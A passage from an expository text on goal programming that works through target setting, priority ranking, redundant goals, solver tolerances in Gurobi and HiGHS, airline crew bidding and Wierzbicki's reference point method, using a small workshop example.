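| 180 | 180 to 210 | 90 to 110 | 90 to 100 |
| 210 | 210 | 110 | 90 |
| 240 | 240 | 140 | 60 |
| 260 | 260 | 160 | 40 |
| 300 or more | 300 | 200 | 0 |

With a profit target of 180, many plans meet all three targets, and the software may return one that earns 180 or one that earns 210. Above 210, each extra unit of profit adds one unit of emissions and takes away one delivery. With a target of 300 or more, only one plan is left after the first step, so the other two goals have no effect. González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, warn that this is likely whenever targets are close to the best possible values.

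In McCarl and Spreen's chair factory example, a low first profit target cost the factory $482. The goals, in order of priority, were a profit of $9,000, 30 hours of idle labour, 25 hours of idle lathe time and a profit of $9,500. After the second step, the plan earned $9,482 and left the lathes idle for 4.4 hours. The third step raised idle lathe time to 20.7 hours and cut profit to exactly $9,000, the first target. The last step could not recover any of the lost profit without undoing the earlier steps. The factory had given up roughly $30 for each extra hour of idle lathe time, without anyone having decided that the time was worth it.

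Some low targets have no effect. Bottoms and Bartlett set a target of 240,000 board feet of lodgepole pine, but by their own figures, the forest would yield about 1.46 million under the option they called "no action".

In weighted goal programming, a goal whose target is out of reach is simply maximised. Lewis gives the example of a factory that makes eight products and has a profit target of $1,000. The most it can earn is $810, by making 20 units each of products A, B and D and 10 of F. Because each dollar of shortfall carries the same penalty, a target of $5,000 would lead to the same plan as one of $1,000.

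Some modellers set unreachable targets on purpose. If every target is out of reach and every miss carries a penalty, any improvement reduces the total penalty, so a weighted model cannot return a dominated plan. But the targets then no longer describe what is good enough, which is their purpose.

### Target ranges and the Coast Guard model

A single number can claim more precision than anyone has. With a target range, every result between two limits counts as equally good. This takes one more pair of deviation variables. For a share x of oil transfers, with a range from 20% to 40%, the modeller writes

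x + n1 − p1 = 20 and x + n2 − p2 = 40

and penalises only n1, the shortfall below 20, and p2, the excess above 40. Monitoring 30% of transfers costs nothing, monitoring 10% gives n1 = 10, and monitoring 55% gives p2 = 15.

The Coast Guard's oil spill model, which Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1976) published in *A goal interval programming model for resource allocation*, uses a target range. To set it, they started with a curve linking the share of transfers monitored to the spill rate (volume spilled divided by volume transferred). Over this they laid a penalty curve made of straight pieces, whose slopes reflected both the managers' preferences and the modellers' confidence in the assumed link at each point. The flat piece became the target range. The penalty there did not have to be zero, and the modellers could adjust the height, the slopes and the range itself to account for other programmes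 competing for the same resources.

Charnes and Cooper proved that any such curve can be rewritten as a sum of absolute values, so ordinary linear programming can handle it as long as the slopes never decrease from left to right. If the curve has slopes k1, k2 and k3 and bends at g1 and g2, then

f(x) = ½(k2 − k1)|x − g1| + ½(k3 − k2)|x − g2| + ½(k1 + k3)x + a constant.

Suppose the penalty falls by 3 for each percentage point up to 20, stays flat to 40 and then rises by 1 per point. These slopes are invented, but they give

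f(x) = 1.5|x − 20| + 0.5|x − 40| − x + 10,

which is 30 at 10%, zero from 20% to 40%, and 20 at 60%. Too little monitoring here costs three times as much per point as too much. Charnes and Cooper caution that slopes like these act as weights of their own, so the modeller has to consider them together with the weights between goals.

The range is an honest way to express a rough estimate, since nobody had good grounds for preferring 25% to 35%. But it may give less freedom than it seems to. Monitoring takes staff and money, and if other goals need the same resources, the solution will cut monitoring to 20%. The lower limit then becomes the real target, so it deserves the most care. Harrald, Leotta and colleagues (1978), two of whom had worked on the model, later described wider problems in *A note on the limitations of goal programming*.

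### Adding misses in different units

Goals in different priority levels can keep their own units, because the computer never adds their deviations together. Bottoms and Bartlett put goals in the same level only if they shared a unit, as budget and profit goals share dollars. Anyone who wants to combine goals with different units in one level has to rescale them first.

Suppose the workshop counts profit in thousands of dollars and emissions in tonnes, and gives both goals equal weight at the same priority level. Making 20 and 80 units misses the profit target of 260 by 40 and meets the emissions target. Making 60 and 40 units meets the profit target and exceeds the emissions target by 40.

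| How the misses are measured | 20 and 80 units | 60 and 40 units | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars, tonnes | 40 | 40 | tie |
| Dollars, tonnes | 40,000 | 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Thousands of dollars, kilograms | 40 | 40,000 | 20 and 80 |
| Share of the target level | 15.4% | 33.3% | 20 and 80 |
| Share of the possible range | 13.3% | 20% | 20 and 80 |

With raw figures, the choice of unit decides the plan. Dividing by the target level removes this effect, but it also changes how much each goal counts. A tonne of emissions is 1/120 of its target and a thousand dollars of profit is 1/260 of its target, so the tonne counts more than twice as much. If the managers tightened the emissions target to 60, each tonne would count twice as much as before, even though they hadn't said that emissions had become more important. González-Pachón and Romero note that the division is impossible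 when the target is zero.

The divisor in the last row is the distance between the lowest and highest possible values, 300 for profit and 200 for emissions. It works with a target of zero and doesn't change when the target does. McCarl and Spreen do something similar in a version of their chair example, dividing profit by 10,500, idle labour by all 125 hours available and idle lathe time by all 230, so that each figure falls between zero and one. Whichever divisor the modeller picks, the managers should see the rate it implies, for example in dollars per tonne, and say whether they accept it.

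### Ratio goals

Many familiar targets are ratios, such as students per teacher, cost per patient or spills per million gallons shipped. Awerbuch, Ecker and Wallace (1976), in *Hidden Nonlinearities in the Application of Goal Programming*, warned that such goals can make a model nonlinear without the modeller noticing. Hannan (1977), in *Effects of Substituting a Linear Goal for a Fractional Goal*, summarised their conclusion: a modeller may not be able to turn a ratio goal directly into a linear one.

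Suppose the workshop wants average emissions of at most 1.2 per unit made. The goal is

(2x1 + x2)/(x1 + x2) + n − p = 1.2.

Multiplying through by x1 + x2 removes the fraction but leaves the term p(x1 + x2), which multiplies one unknown by another. Replacing that term with a new deviation u makes the goal linear, but minimising u then minimises the total excess emissions rather than the excess per unit, p.

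The ratio and the shortcut can rank plans differently. Making 10 units of each product gives emissions of 30, or 1.5 per unit. Making 40 units of the first product and 60 of the second gives 140, or 1.4 per unit. The larger plan is closer to the ratio target, but it exceeds its allowance of 120 by 20, while the smaller plan exceeds its allowance of 24 by only 6. The shortcut therefore favours the smaller plan, and it tends to favour plans that make less. It is safe for a hard constraint, and also when some plan meets the ratio target, because u and p are then zero for the same plans. Soyster and Lev (1978) explained the difference geometrically in *An Interpretation of Fractional Objectives in Goal Programming*.

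If the target is out of reach, the modeller can minimise u/(x1 + x2), which equals p. Kornbluth and Steuer (1981), in *Goal programming with linear fractional criteria*, show that this works for a preemptive model with one ratio goal in each priority level, because standard methods can minimise a single ratio of linear expressions. With two ratio goals in one level, the sum of the two fractions is usually not such a ratio, and it may have several local optima, plans that are best only among similar ones. For that case, Kornbluth and Steuer compute a set of efficient corner solutions and let the decision maker choose among them, so they need not weight one ratio against another.

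### A school budget in Virginia

All of these choices need data that a public body may not have. Roberts (1976), in *A critique of goal programming for public sector decisions*, applied the method to the education budget of Wise County, Virginia. He concluded that the model's rigidity and the lack of adequate data severely limited its use for public allocation problems. He also considered a version that would follow a budget over time, but thought it possible only if goal programming became part of a larger computer simulation.

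A food programme for women, infants and children had a better experience, at least by its modellers' account. *A Goal Programming Example in Public Health Resource Allocation* describes a model built to help state officials divide the programme's resources, with service levels for six categories of participants as the goals. Officials could adjust the importance of each goal, and the modellers considered the method flexible enough to handle differences between states. It is easier to count the people a food programme serves than to measure what a school board's pupils learn, which may explain part of the contrast.

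## Ranking the goals and solving them in order

After setting their targets, the workshop's managers have to rank them. Suppose they put emissions first, profit second and deliveries third. Ordinary linear programming software can then find the plan in at most one run per priority level.

### One level at a time

Write a1 for the weighted sum of unwanted deviations at the top priority level, a2 for the sum at the next level, and so on. A textbook supplement from McGraw-Hill (2021) sets out the usual procedure:

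1. Minimise a1 within the hard constraints, and call the lowest value a1*.
2. Add the constraint a1 = a1*, then minimise a2.
3. Add a2 = a2*, minimise a3, and carry on down the list.
4. Stop when only one plan is left or the list ends.

If the lowest value at some level is zero, its goals act as hard constraints for the levels below.

In the workshop example, the top level minimises p1, the excess of emissions over 120. Many plans bring p1 to zero, including closing the workshop. Plans with emissions above 120 are eliminated.

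The next level minimises the profit shortfall n2 among the plans that remain. Their highest profit is 220, the same as with a hard ceiling on emissions and 40 short of the target. Profit is 3x1 + 2x2, the sum of machine hours (x1 + x2) and emissions (2x1 + x2), so a plan with a profit of 220 must use both limits in full. The only such plan makes 20 units of the first product and 80 of the second, so the software can stop without running the third level. Deliveries are 80, ten short of their target.

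The procedure fixes the result of each level but leaves the plan open for as long as possible. This matters when several goals share a level. Suppose the managers rank profit and deliveries together below emissions, with equal weights on the raw misses. Making 10 and 90 units misses profit by 50 and meets the delivery target. Making 20 and 80 misses profit by 40 and deliveries by 10. Both plans miss by 50 in total, as do all the plans between them that use the full 100 hours. The new constraint fixes this total but not how it is divided between the two goals, so a lower-ranked goal could still decide between these plans.

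Managers can also put one objective at two levels, as in the chair factory example, where profit came both first and last. In McGraw-Hill's example, the fictional Dewright Company does this with the size of its workforce when choosing how much to make of three new products. The plan from a weighted model requires 833 new employees, an increase of more than 20%. The managers would rather avoid this, so they give top priority to having no more than 4,000 employees and investing no more than $55 million. At the second level they put a long-run profit of at least $125 million and a workforce of at least 4,000. The solution meets every target except profit, which comes to $116.25 million. The weighted plan would have reached $125 million, so the company gives up $8.75 million to avoid 833 hires, or about $10,500 per hire.

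### How much the order matters

Three goals can be ranked in six ways. With the workshop's original targets, the six rankings lead to only three plans.

| Ranking | Units made | Emissions (at most 120) | Profit (at least 260) | Deliveries (at least 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions, profit, deliveries | 20 and 80 | 120 | 220 | 80 |
| Emissions, deliveries, profit | 10 and 90 | 110 | 210 | 90 |
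| Deliveries first, the others in either order | 10 and 90 | 110 | 210 | 90 |
| Profit first, the others in either order | 60 and 40 | 160 | 260 | 40 |

If the managers lower the profit target to 200, the order of the goals stops mattering. Making 10 and 90 units meets all three targets, as do a number of other plans, and every ranking gives this same set of plans.

With emissions ranked first and profit second, any profit target of 220 or more leads to 20 and 80 units. Below 220, lowering the target by one unit allows one more delivery, so a target of 215 leads to 15 and 85 units, and a target of 210 leads to 10 and 90. Lowering the profit target to 210 therefore has the same effect as ranking deliveries above profit.

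Loosening the emissions target to 130 has opposite effects on the two lower-ranked goals. Profit can rise to 230, with 30 units of the first product and 70 of the second, but deliveries fall from 80 to 70.

The target levels determine whether the goals conflict and how much room is left to meet the lower-ranked ones. Since the ranking just determines which goal gives way in a conflict, managers who argue only about the order may be arguing about the less important choice.

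### Preemptive weights

With Charnes and Cooper's factors, the ranked problem becomes a single expression to minimise:

M1p1 + M2n2 + M3n3, with M1 ≫ M2 ≫ M3.

The sign ≫ means that no real multiple of M2 reaches M1. Ordinary positive numbers can't satisfy this condition, so the M's are labels for rank.

Software can treat the priority weights as labels. McGraw-Hill describes a version of the simplex method that solves a problem with two levels in one run. Each figure that guides the next move has the form aM + b, where M is the weight on the higher level. The software compares the a's first and uses the b's only to break ties. With more levels, each figure has more parts, which the software compares in order of priority.

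Ordinary weights often give the same answer as ranking, and they need not be large. Suppose the workshop uses weights W1, W2 and W3 for emissions, profit and deliveries. Starting from 20 and 80 units, moving one hour to the first product adds one unit of excess emissions and one missed delivery, and reduces the profit shortfall by one. The move raises the total penalty if W1 + W3 is greater than W2. Moving an hour the other way raises it if W2 is greater than W3. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 satisfy both conditions and reproduce the ranked solution. In the Dewright example, multiplying the top-level weights by anything above 2.625 is enough to do the same.

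Sherali and Soyster proved in 1983 that suitable weights exist for any linear problem of this kind. A linear problem has a finite number of corners, so any corner that does worse than necessary on the top goal does so by at least some minimum amount. A large enough weight on the top goal therefore outweighs anything such a corner could gain on the lower-ranked goals.

Replacing the ranking with a large weight W on the top goal can fail when the penalties are curved. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the miss on the top goal is x², and the miss on the next goal is 1 − x. The ranked answer is x = 0. But the weighted total Wx² + 1 − x is lowest at x = 1/(2W), which gets closer to zero as W grows but never reaches it.

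Even in linear problems, the modeller doesn't usually know how large the weights must be, and the required size depends on the units, as in any weighted sum. Choosing very large weights to be safe causes rounding errors. *Multiple Objectives*, part of the manual for the commercial solver Gurobi, advises against weights above a million. Solving one priority level at a time avoids these problems.

### Redundant goals

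Because the workshop ranks emissions and profit above deliveries, its delivery goal has no effect on the plan. The managers could set the delivery target at 50 or at 5,000 and still get 20 and 80 units. Once the goals at one priority level leave only one possible plan, every goal below that level is redundant. González-Pachón and Romero call such goals "mere ornaments".

A long list of priority levels and the overambitious targets discussed earlier both make this likely. González-Pachón and Romero also point to goals that penalise a miss in either direction, because an exact target leaves much less room than a minimum or a maximum. If the workshop had to emit exactly 110 and earn exactly 200, those two targets would fix both quantities, and the only possible plan would be 20 and 70 units.

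A sample program for a commercial solver has a redundant goal. Heipcke (2022), in *Using multi-objective solving*, models a company that makes two electrical products, A and B, and has four ranked goals:

1. a profit of at least $200, at $7 for each A and $6 for each B;
2. at least 40 units of B, to fulfil a contract;
3. exactly 120 hours of wiring, at 2 hours for each A and 3 for each B;
4. exactly 300 hours of assembly, at 6 hours for each A and 5 for each B.

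Forty units of B take up all 120 wiring hours, so the first three goals fix the plan at no A and 40 B. Profit is $240, and 100 assembly hours go unused, which the fourth goal cannot change. If the company swapped the last two goals, it would make 15 A and 42 B and earn $357, with 36 hours of overtime in wiring. Whether that is better depends on the cost of overtime, but someone who saw only the first plan might not realise there was a choice.

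To find redundant goals, a modeller can hold the results fixed after each level and calculate the lowest and highest values that each remaining objective can still take. If the two are equal, the goal can't affect the plan. In the workshop, deliveries could be anything from 0 to 100 after the emissions level, but only 80 after the profit level. A goal also has no effect if every remaining plan already meets it. When deliveries come first, for example, the 90 units leave time for at most 10 of the first product, so emissions can't exceed 110 and the target of 120 is always met.

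Linear programming software reports reduced costs, which are a quicker way to check whether a plan is unique. A reduced cost is the amount by which the current objective would worsen for each unit added to a variable that is now zero. If none of these costs is zero, the plan is unique. At 20 and 80 units, the workshop uses all its machine hours and its entire emissions allowance. Leaving one unit of either unused would lower profit by one unit, so any change to the plan would reduce profit.

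In *Redundancy in lexicographic goal programming* (1989), Amador and Romero checked 20 published models for redundant goals and found that almost 26% of the priority levels were redundant. According to González-Pachón and Romero's later summary, all but one of the models had at least one redundant level, and about half had two or more. The sample is small and old, and modellers may have become more careful since. But the targets and the number of levels cause the redundancy, so better software would not remove it.

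Redundancy matters most when the list of goals is also a public statement. If a council ranks parks sixth and the first three goals determine the budget, residents may believe that the model took parks into account. The council could merge some levels and weight the goals within them, lower a target near the top, or accept a slightly worse result on a higher goal.

### Tolerances

A tolerance is the amount by which a higher-ranked result may worsen to leave room for the goals below. If the workshop's managers allow profit to fall 10 below its best value of 220, the third-level solution can be 10 and 90 units, which meets the delivery target. If they instead allow emissions to exceed 120 by 5, profit rises to 225, with 25 and 75 units. This is plan B, which came last under strict ranking in the first comparison of the workshop's plans.

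Commercial solvers let the user set a tolerance as a fixed amount or a percentage. In Gurobi's example, the lowest value of the top objective is 100 and the tolerance is 20, so the next level may use any solution scoring up to 120. If the user sets both, Gurobi applies the looser one in problems with whole-number variables. The open-source solver HiGHS applies the tighter one, according to its *Further features*. With a best value of 100, a fixed tolerance of 5 and a percentage tolerance of 10%, Gurobi would allow 110 and HiGHS 105.

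Percentage allowances need care in goal programming because their size depends on what the percentage is taken of. A goal that is met has a miss of zero, so a percentage of the miss leaves no room. When profit is 40 short, 5% of the miss is 2, but 5% of the profit earned is 11. An allowance of 2 would let deliveries rise only to 82, while an allowance of 11 would let them reach their target of 90.

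A constant in the objective can also change how much loss a percentage tolerance allows. In FICO's *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions*, a worked example from another solver's manual, the top objective is to maximise 5x + 2y − 20. Its best value is about −4.6, so a 10% tolerance allows a loss of about 0.46. Without the −20, the best value would be about 15.4 and the same tolerance would allow a loss of about 1.54, although the constant doesn't affect which plan is best.

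With a tolerance, the higher goal has strict priority only outside the permitted band. Inside the band, the lower goal comes first, and the solver will use the whole allowance if that improves the lower goal at all. Suppose the managers allow 5 extra units of emissions and each one adds a cent to profit. The solver will add all 5 to gain five cents. The managers should therefore set the tolerance at a loss they could accept in return for almost nothing. If they would accept the loss only for a large enough gain in profit, they need a weight that specifies how much profit justifies each extra unit of emissions.

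#### When the tolerance means something else

In purely linear problems, the solver may not treat the tolerance as a limit on how much a higher-ranked objective can worsen. In *Apparent bug using degradation in hierarchical multi objectives*, Luiz, a user of Gurobi 12.0.1, describes a small model with two variables, x and y, between 0 and 50, and the constraint 2x + y ≥ 10. The top objective was to minimise x + y, with a tolerance of 1, and the next was to minimise x. The lowest possible value of x + y is 5, at x = 5 and y = 0. Luiz expected the second step to stop at x = 4 and y = 2, where the total is 6, but the solver returned x = 0 and y = 10, where the total is 10.

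Gurobi's staff replied that this was not a bug. For linear problems, the solver fixes the variables whose reduced costs are greater than the tolerance and leaves the others free, without adding a constraint on the earlier result. Here, raising y by 1 lets x fall by 0.5, so the total rises by 0.5, which is y's reduced cost. Because this is below the tolerance of 1, the solver left y free and the first result unprotected.

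By the same rule, a tolerance of 5 would remove the workshop's top goal. The reduced cost of excess emissions is 1, so the solver would leave emissions unrestricted and then meet the profit target. Emissions would reach 160, though the managers had meant to allow only 125.

This method is popular because it is usually faster than adding constraints. IBM's *Solving multiple objective problems* describes it for the CPLEX solver, and FICO's *MULTIOBJOPS* lists it as the default for Xpress. According to Gurobi's manual, the size of the tolerance does not determine how much the earlier result can worsen. To enforce a limit on that worsening, Gurobi's staff suggest adding a dummy binary variable, which makes the solver use its slower integer method. A modeller can also run the levels one by one and add the constraints by hand.

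Whole-number problems have another source of slack. To save time, a solver can stop once it has proved its solution is within a certain distance, called the gap, of the best possible one. Gurobi's formula then allows later levels to use up any remaining gap. In *Multi-objective optimization*, a post on Gurobi's support forum, a user set both tolerances to almost zero, but the top objective still worsened from 2021.1 to 2023.3. The gap was 0.5%, or about 10 units. When the user cut it to 0.001%, the loss shrank.

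### Crew bidding by seniority

Some airlines let their pilots bid for work and grant the bids in order of seniority, so each pilot is a priority level. Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier (2022), in *Linear Lexicographic Optimization and Preferential Bidding System*, solved problems of this kind for Air France with up to 150 pilots.

The airline first groups its flights into pairings, which are sequences of flights that start and end at the same base. Pilots state preferences, such as morning flights or a certain destination, and the system turns these into points for each pairing. A pilot's score is their total points for the month. The solver maximises the most senior pilot's score, then the next pilot's score without lowering the first, and so on down the list. This is ranked optimisation rather than strict goal programming because it has no target levels, but the priority levels work in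 the same way.

Hard constraints limit what senior pilots can take. Someone has to fly every pairing, and every pilot needs a legal schedule, which in a 30-day month means at most 17 working days and 85 flight hours, with at least seven days off in a row.

Even with 150 levels, the lower ones can still affect the solution, because each score depends only on that pilot's own schedule and pilots often state only a few preferences. Many schedules can therefore give a senior pilot the same top score, which leaves choices for the pilots ranked below.

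Earlier methods often discarded those choices. Two programs for Qantas, published in 1978 and 1988, went down the seniority list and gave each pilot the best-scoring pairings still available. A 1998 method for Air Canada used optimisation to find a top-scoring schedule for each pilot, but fixed that schedule before moving to the next pilot. If a senior pilot had two equally good schedules, the method could pick the one that contained a flight the next pilot wanted. In 2007, Achour and colleagues corrected this by keeping all of a pilot's best schedules open until only one remained possible. Their method solved problems with up to 91 pilots, but the hardest took more than five days.

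Combining all the pilots' scores into one weighted sum works only for small groups. If scores are whole numbers below M, the modeller can weight pilot i of m by M^(m − i). With M = 10, scores of 7, 4 and 9 become 749, and one more point for a senior pilot outweighs any change in the scores of the pilots below. If scores go up to 99, each pilot needs two digits. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the method can handle only about eight pilots.

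Other researchers have tried to avoid this limit by using arithmetic that includes infinitely small numbers, which makes truly preemptive weights possible. Tellache and colleagues report that one such method took about 32 hours on a problem with 200 objectives.

Their own method starts with a few schedules for each pilot, because there are far too many to list, and adds others that could improve the result. To judge a new schedule, the method computes a reduced cost for every pilot's score and orders these figures by seniority. An effect on a junior pilot counts only if the figures for everyone more senior are equal.

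They tested the method on 36 problems from Air France and found proven best solutions to 27 of them, all but one in around an hour or less. The other nine problems had between 70 and 100 pilots. In these, the most senior pilot without a proven best score was on average between 38th and 53rd on the list, depending on problem size.

Rounding was a constant difficulty. If the software put two solutions in the wrong order for one pilot, the pilots further down could lose heavily. Even though the method is exact, the software therefore had to treat numbers as equal when they differed by less than a small tolerance. Solving the problem with 150 pilots and 497 pairings took almost a day, which Tellache and colleagues consider acceptable for monthly schedules.

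## Checking the answer: missed improvements and refused trade-offs

Once the software has returned a plan, the managers can check whether another plan is better on some objective and worse on none, and whether the ranking has ruled out a trade-off they would gladly have made. Critics of goal programming raised both problems in the 1970s and 1980s. Modellers can now fix the first easily. The second is harder to fix because a strict ranking is meant to rule out trade-offs.

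### Meeting every target and missing an improvement

Suppose the workshop's managers want emissions of at most 120, profit of at least 200 and at least 90 deliveries. Both of these plans meet all three targets.

| Units made | Machine hours | Emissions | Profit | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 90 | 97 | 104 | 201 | 90 |
| 4 and 96 | 100 | 104 | 204 | 96 |

The second plan dominates the first, but the goal program rates them as equal because neither has any unwanted deviations. The managers could get either plan, depending on where the algorithm stops.

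The plans that meet all three targets form a triangle with corners at about (6.7, 90), (10, 90) and (0, 100) units. Only the plans on the edge between the last two corners, which use all 100 machine hours, are Pareto efficient. A simplex solver stops at a corner, and nothing in the model prevents it from stopping at the first.

One more linear program can check whether a plan is efficient. It maximises the total improvement across the objectives while keeping each one at its present value or better. If the largest possible total is zero, the plan is efficient. For the plan of 7 and 90 units, the largest total is 12, because making 1 and 99 units instead keeps profit at 201, cuts emissions by 3 and adds 9 deliveries. The management scientist Edward Hannan published a test for this purpose in 1980.

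### Ambitious targets are not enough

Replacing easy targets with harder ones can fail, as Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992) show in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*. In their example, two quantities, x1 and x2, should both be as low as possible. The efficient solutions form the line from (1, 2) to (2, 1), which is what the constraints x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 3 would give. The targets are 0 for x1 and 3 for x2.

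No solution meets both targets, because x1 can't fall below 1. The point (1, 3) misses the first target by the smallest possible amount and hits the second exactly. It is therefore optimal in the weighted, minmax and ranked forms, with any non-negative weights. But (1, 2) has the same x1 and a lower x2.

The two targets can't both be reached, but the target of 3 is too easy by itself, and one easy target is enough to allow a dominated answer. A modeller can avoid this by setting each target out of reach even on its own. A method from 1976, called the displaced ideal, relies on such targets. Wierzbicki (1998) objects to it in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, because goal programming appeals to people by letting them name a goal and try to come close to it, and that appeal is lost if they may name only unrealistic goals.

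### An extra step at the end of the list

In 1981 Masud and Hwang proposed a simpler repair that keeps the targets unchanged and adds one more priority level at the bottom of the list. This level maximises the sum of the wanted deviations, which are the amounts by which results beat their targets. In Ogryczak and Lahoda's example, the higher levels hold x1 at 1 and the new level brings x2 down from 3 to 2.

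The answer then can't be dominated. A plan that dominated it would miss no target by more, have no smaller surplus, and do better on at least one target or surplus. That plan would have scored better at one of the higher levels or at the new one, so it would have been the solution instead.

With the workshop's targets of 120, 200 and 90, the extra level gives 0 and 100 units. Emissions are 20 below the target, profit is exactly on it and deliveries are 10 above, a total of 30. This total adds emissions to money. If the workshop counted profit in units a third of the size, so that every profit figure tripled, the extra level would give 10 and 90 units instead. Both plans are efficient, so the extra level has ruled out dominated plans, but its choice among the efficient ones depends on the units of measurement.

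*Preemptive Reference Point Method* (Ogryczak, 1997) deals with this by ranking the surpluses too. The model first minimises the misses in order of priority, then maximises the surpluses in their own order of priority. The two orders can differ, because people may care a lot about reaching a level and little about exceeding it. The workshop's managers get 10 and 90 units if they put surplus profit first, and 0 and 100 if they put surplus deliveries first.

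The paper's example is an advertising budget. Every $1,000 buys 10,000 exposures on television or 7,500 on radio. The managers want, in order of priority, to spend at most $100,000, reach at least 750,000 exposures and spend at most $70,000 on television. After that they want as many exposures as possible, then lower total spending, then lower spending on television. The new model allocates $70,000 to television and $30,000 to radio, for 925,000 exposures. A model that can only penalise deviations allocates all $100,000 to radio, for 750,000 exposures.

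The comparison makes the new method look slightly better than it is. The all-radio plan isn't dominated, because it spends nothing on television, and it ranked first only because the old model penalised every exposure above 750,000. A modeller who gave the fourth level a separate exposure goal with an unreachable target, say 2 million, would have got the same $70,000 and $30,000 from an ordinary ranked program. The second ranking is still tidier, because it doesn't need a false target.

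### The reference point method

Wierzbicki himself responded by changing what it means to come close to a target. He developed the reference point method around 1980 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, at first for environmental models. The target levels together form a reference point that guides the search, but the search doesn't stop just because they have been reached. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, had concluded that any point, attainable or not, can serve as the reference point and the answer will still be Pareto efficient.

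For objectives that should be low, a simple version of the method minimises

s = max λi(qi − ai) + ε Σ λi(qi − ai).

Here qi is the result on objective i, ai is its target, and λi is a positive scaling factor that puts the objectives into comparable units. The first term is the largest scaled difference, which is the one for the worst-served objective. The second term is the sum of all the differences, multiplied by a very small positive number ε.

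Unlike the penalties in a goal program, the differences can be negative. A result better than its target lowers the score, so the optimisation continues past the target. With λ = 1, the scores in Ogryczak and Lahoda's example are as follows.

| Solution | x1 − 0 | x2 − 3 | Larger difference | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + ε |
| (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
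| (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first term has the same value for (1, 3) and (1, 2), so the small second term breaks the tie in favor of (1, 2). Without that term, the method could still return a dominated solution.

For an objective that should be high, the difference is the target minus the result. With workshop targets of 120 for emissions, 200 for profit and 90 for deliveries, and equal scaling, the method chooses 5 and 95 units. This plan gives emissions of 105, profit of 205 and deliveries of 95, and no other plan beats all three targets by at least 5. With the original targets of 120, 260 and 90, which conflict, the method chooses 35 and 65 units and misses the targets by 15, 25 and 25. If the targets exactly match the results of an efficient plan, the method returns that plan.

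Wierzbicki compares the software to a perfect staff working for a boss who sets the levels to aim for. If the levels are easy to reach, Simon's satisficing staff would stop once it reached them, while the perfect staff would keep improving the plan. Wierzbicki adds that only a computer program could always behave this way. The program also does not interfere with the boss's preferences. In *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980) used the method to produce a series of efficient solutions for the decision maker to examine, without assuming that any of them had to maximise a utility function.

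In goal programming terms, the method rewards wanted deviations by giving them negative weights. This breaks the usual argument that the shortfall and the excess are never both positive. For an objective that should be low, with penalty w on each unit of excess and reward v on each unit below the target, raising both deviations by one changes the total by w − v. If v were larger than w, the software could lower the total without limit and without changing the plan. Ogryczak (1992), in *A Goal Programming Model of the Reference Point Method*, proves that this problem does not arise as long as v is smaller than w. Ogryczak calls negative weights a crucial change in the philosophy of goal programming, but declines to debate whether the result is still goal programming.

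The reference point method has an advantage over weighted sums when the options are separate items, such as three building designs. Suppose the designs are scored on two objectives, where higher is better, and get (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is efficient, but no weighted sum picks it, because one of the other two always gets a higher total. With a reference point of (5, 5), the reference point method picks the third design because its worst shortfall is 1, while the other two each have a worst shortfall of 5.

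The number ε also limits how much another objective must gain to justify a loss on the worst-served one. With λ = 1, a one-unit loss is justified if another objective gains more than 1 + 1/ε units, which is 101 units when ε = 0.01. Wierzbicki thinks such a limit matches how people decide, since they rarely object to a tiny loss on one objective if another improves considerably.

The standard method has no priority levels, which is a drawback for managers who want emissions to come first. It can also miss one target to gain a surplus on another. Ogryczak's 1997 paper gives an example with three objectives that should be low. The first result exceeds the first target by 1 and meets the other two exactly. The second result exceeds the first and second targets by 1 each and beats the third by 10. The largest miss is 1 in both, so with equal scaling the sum decides, and the method selects the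 second result, which misses two targets. The ranked version compares all the misses before any surplus, so it selects the first, which misses only one.

### Aspiration and reservation levels

The scaling factors λ are effectively weights, and managers find them no easier to set. In a later form of the method, managers instead name two levels for each objective. The aspiration level is the result they would like. The reservation level is the result they ought to get if at all possible. Reservation levels aren't hard constraints, because the software still returns a plan when none can reach them all.

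Each objective then gets a score. With aspiration level a and reservation level r, a result q between them scores

(q − r)/(a − r),

which is 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration level. The formula works in either direction, since r is above a for objectives that should be low. Past the aspiration level the score rises more slowly, and below the reservation level it drops more steeply. The software maximises the lowest score, again with a small extra term for the sum.

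Suppose the workshop's managers choose the levels in the next table. The best plan is to make 30 and 70 units.

| Objective | Aspiration level | Reservation level | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 120 | 160 | 130 | 0.75 |
| Profit | 260 | 200 | 230 | 0.5 |
| Deliveries | 90 | 50 | 70 | 0.5 |

If they raise the reservation level for profit to 220, the plan moves to 35 and 65 units, and profit rises to 235.

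The distance between the aspiration and reservation levels acts as a weight. In the table, 60 units of profit count as much as 40 deliveries, a rate of 1.5 to one. With the higher reservation level, the rate is one to one. The managers have therefore set an exchange rate between profit and deliveries without anyone asking them for one. A manager who names a very strict reservation level to sound firm also makes that objective count for more.

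### Should a satisficer mind?

Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, sets out formally how classical goal programming conflicts with Pareto efficiency. Classical goal programming assumes that no result is better than the full set of targets. Pareto efficiency assumes that improving one objective without harming another always makes a result better. These assumptions contradict each other when some plan beats the targets.

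Someone who values 90 deliveries as much as 96 will keep the first assumption and has no reason to call 7 and 90 units a mistake. That attitude can be sensible for a staffing level, where more isn't better, but it is strange for profit. The reference point method has a separate formula for objectives, such as staffing, that should stay close to a given figure.

Simon's house seller had to answer each offer without knowing what would follow. But a goal programmer's constraints already describe all the plans, and one more run of the software will find an efficient one. A satisficer who doesn't care about the extra six deliveries loses nothing by accepting them.

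A factor left out of the model can change this. Making 7 and 90 units leaves three machine hours free. If a machine breaks down for three hours, the workshop can still carry out that plan, but making 4 and 96 units becomes impossible. According to González-Pachón and Romero, the goal programming pioneer James Ignizio argued in 1999 that efficient solutions in fields such as engineering design can be so unstable that it may be sensible to disregard efficiency and look for a stable solution.

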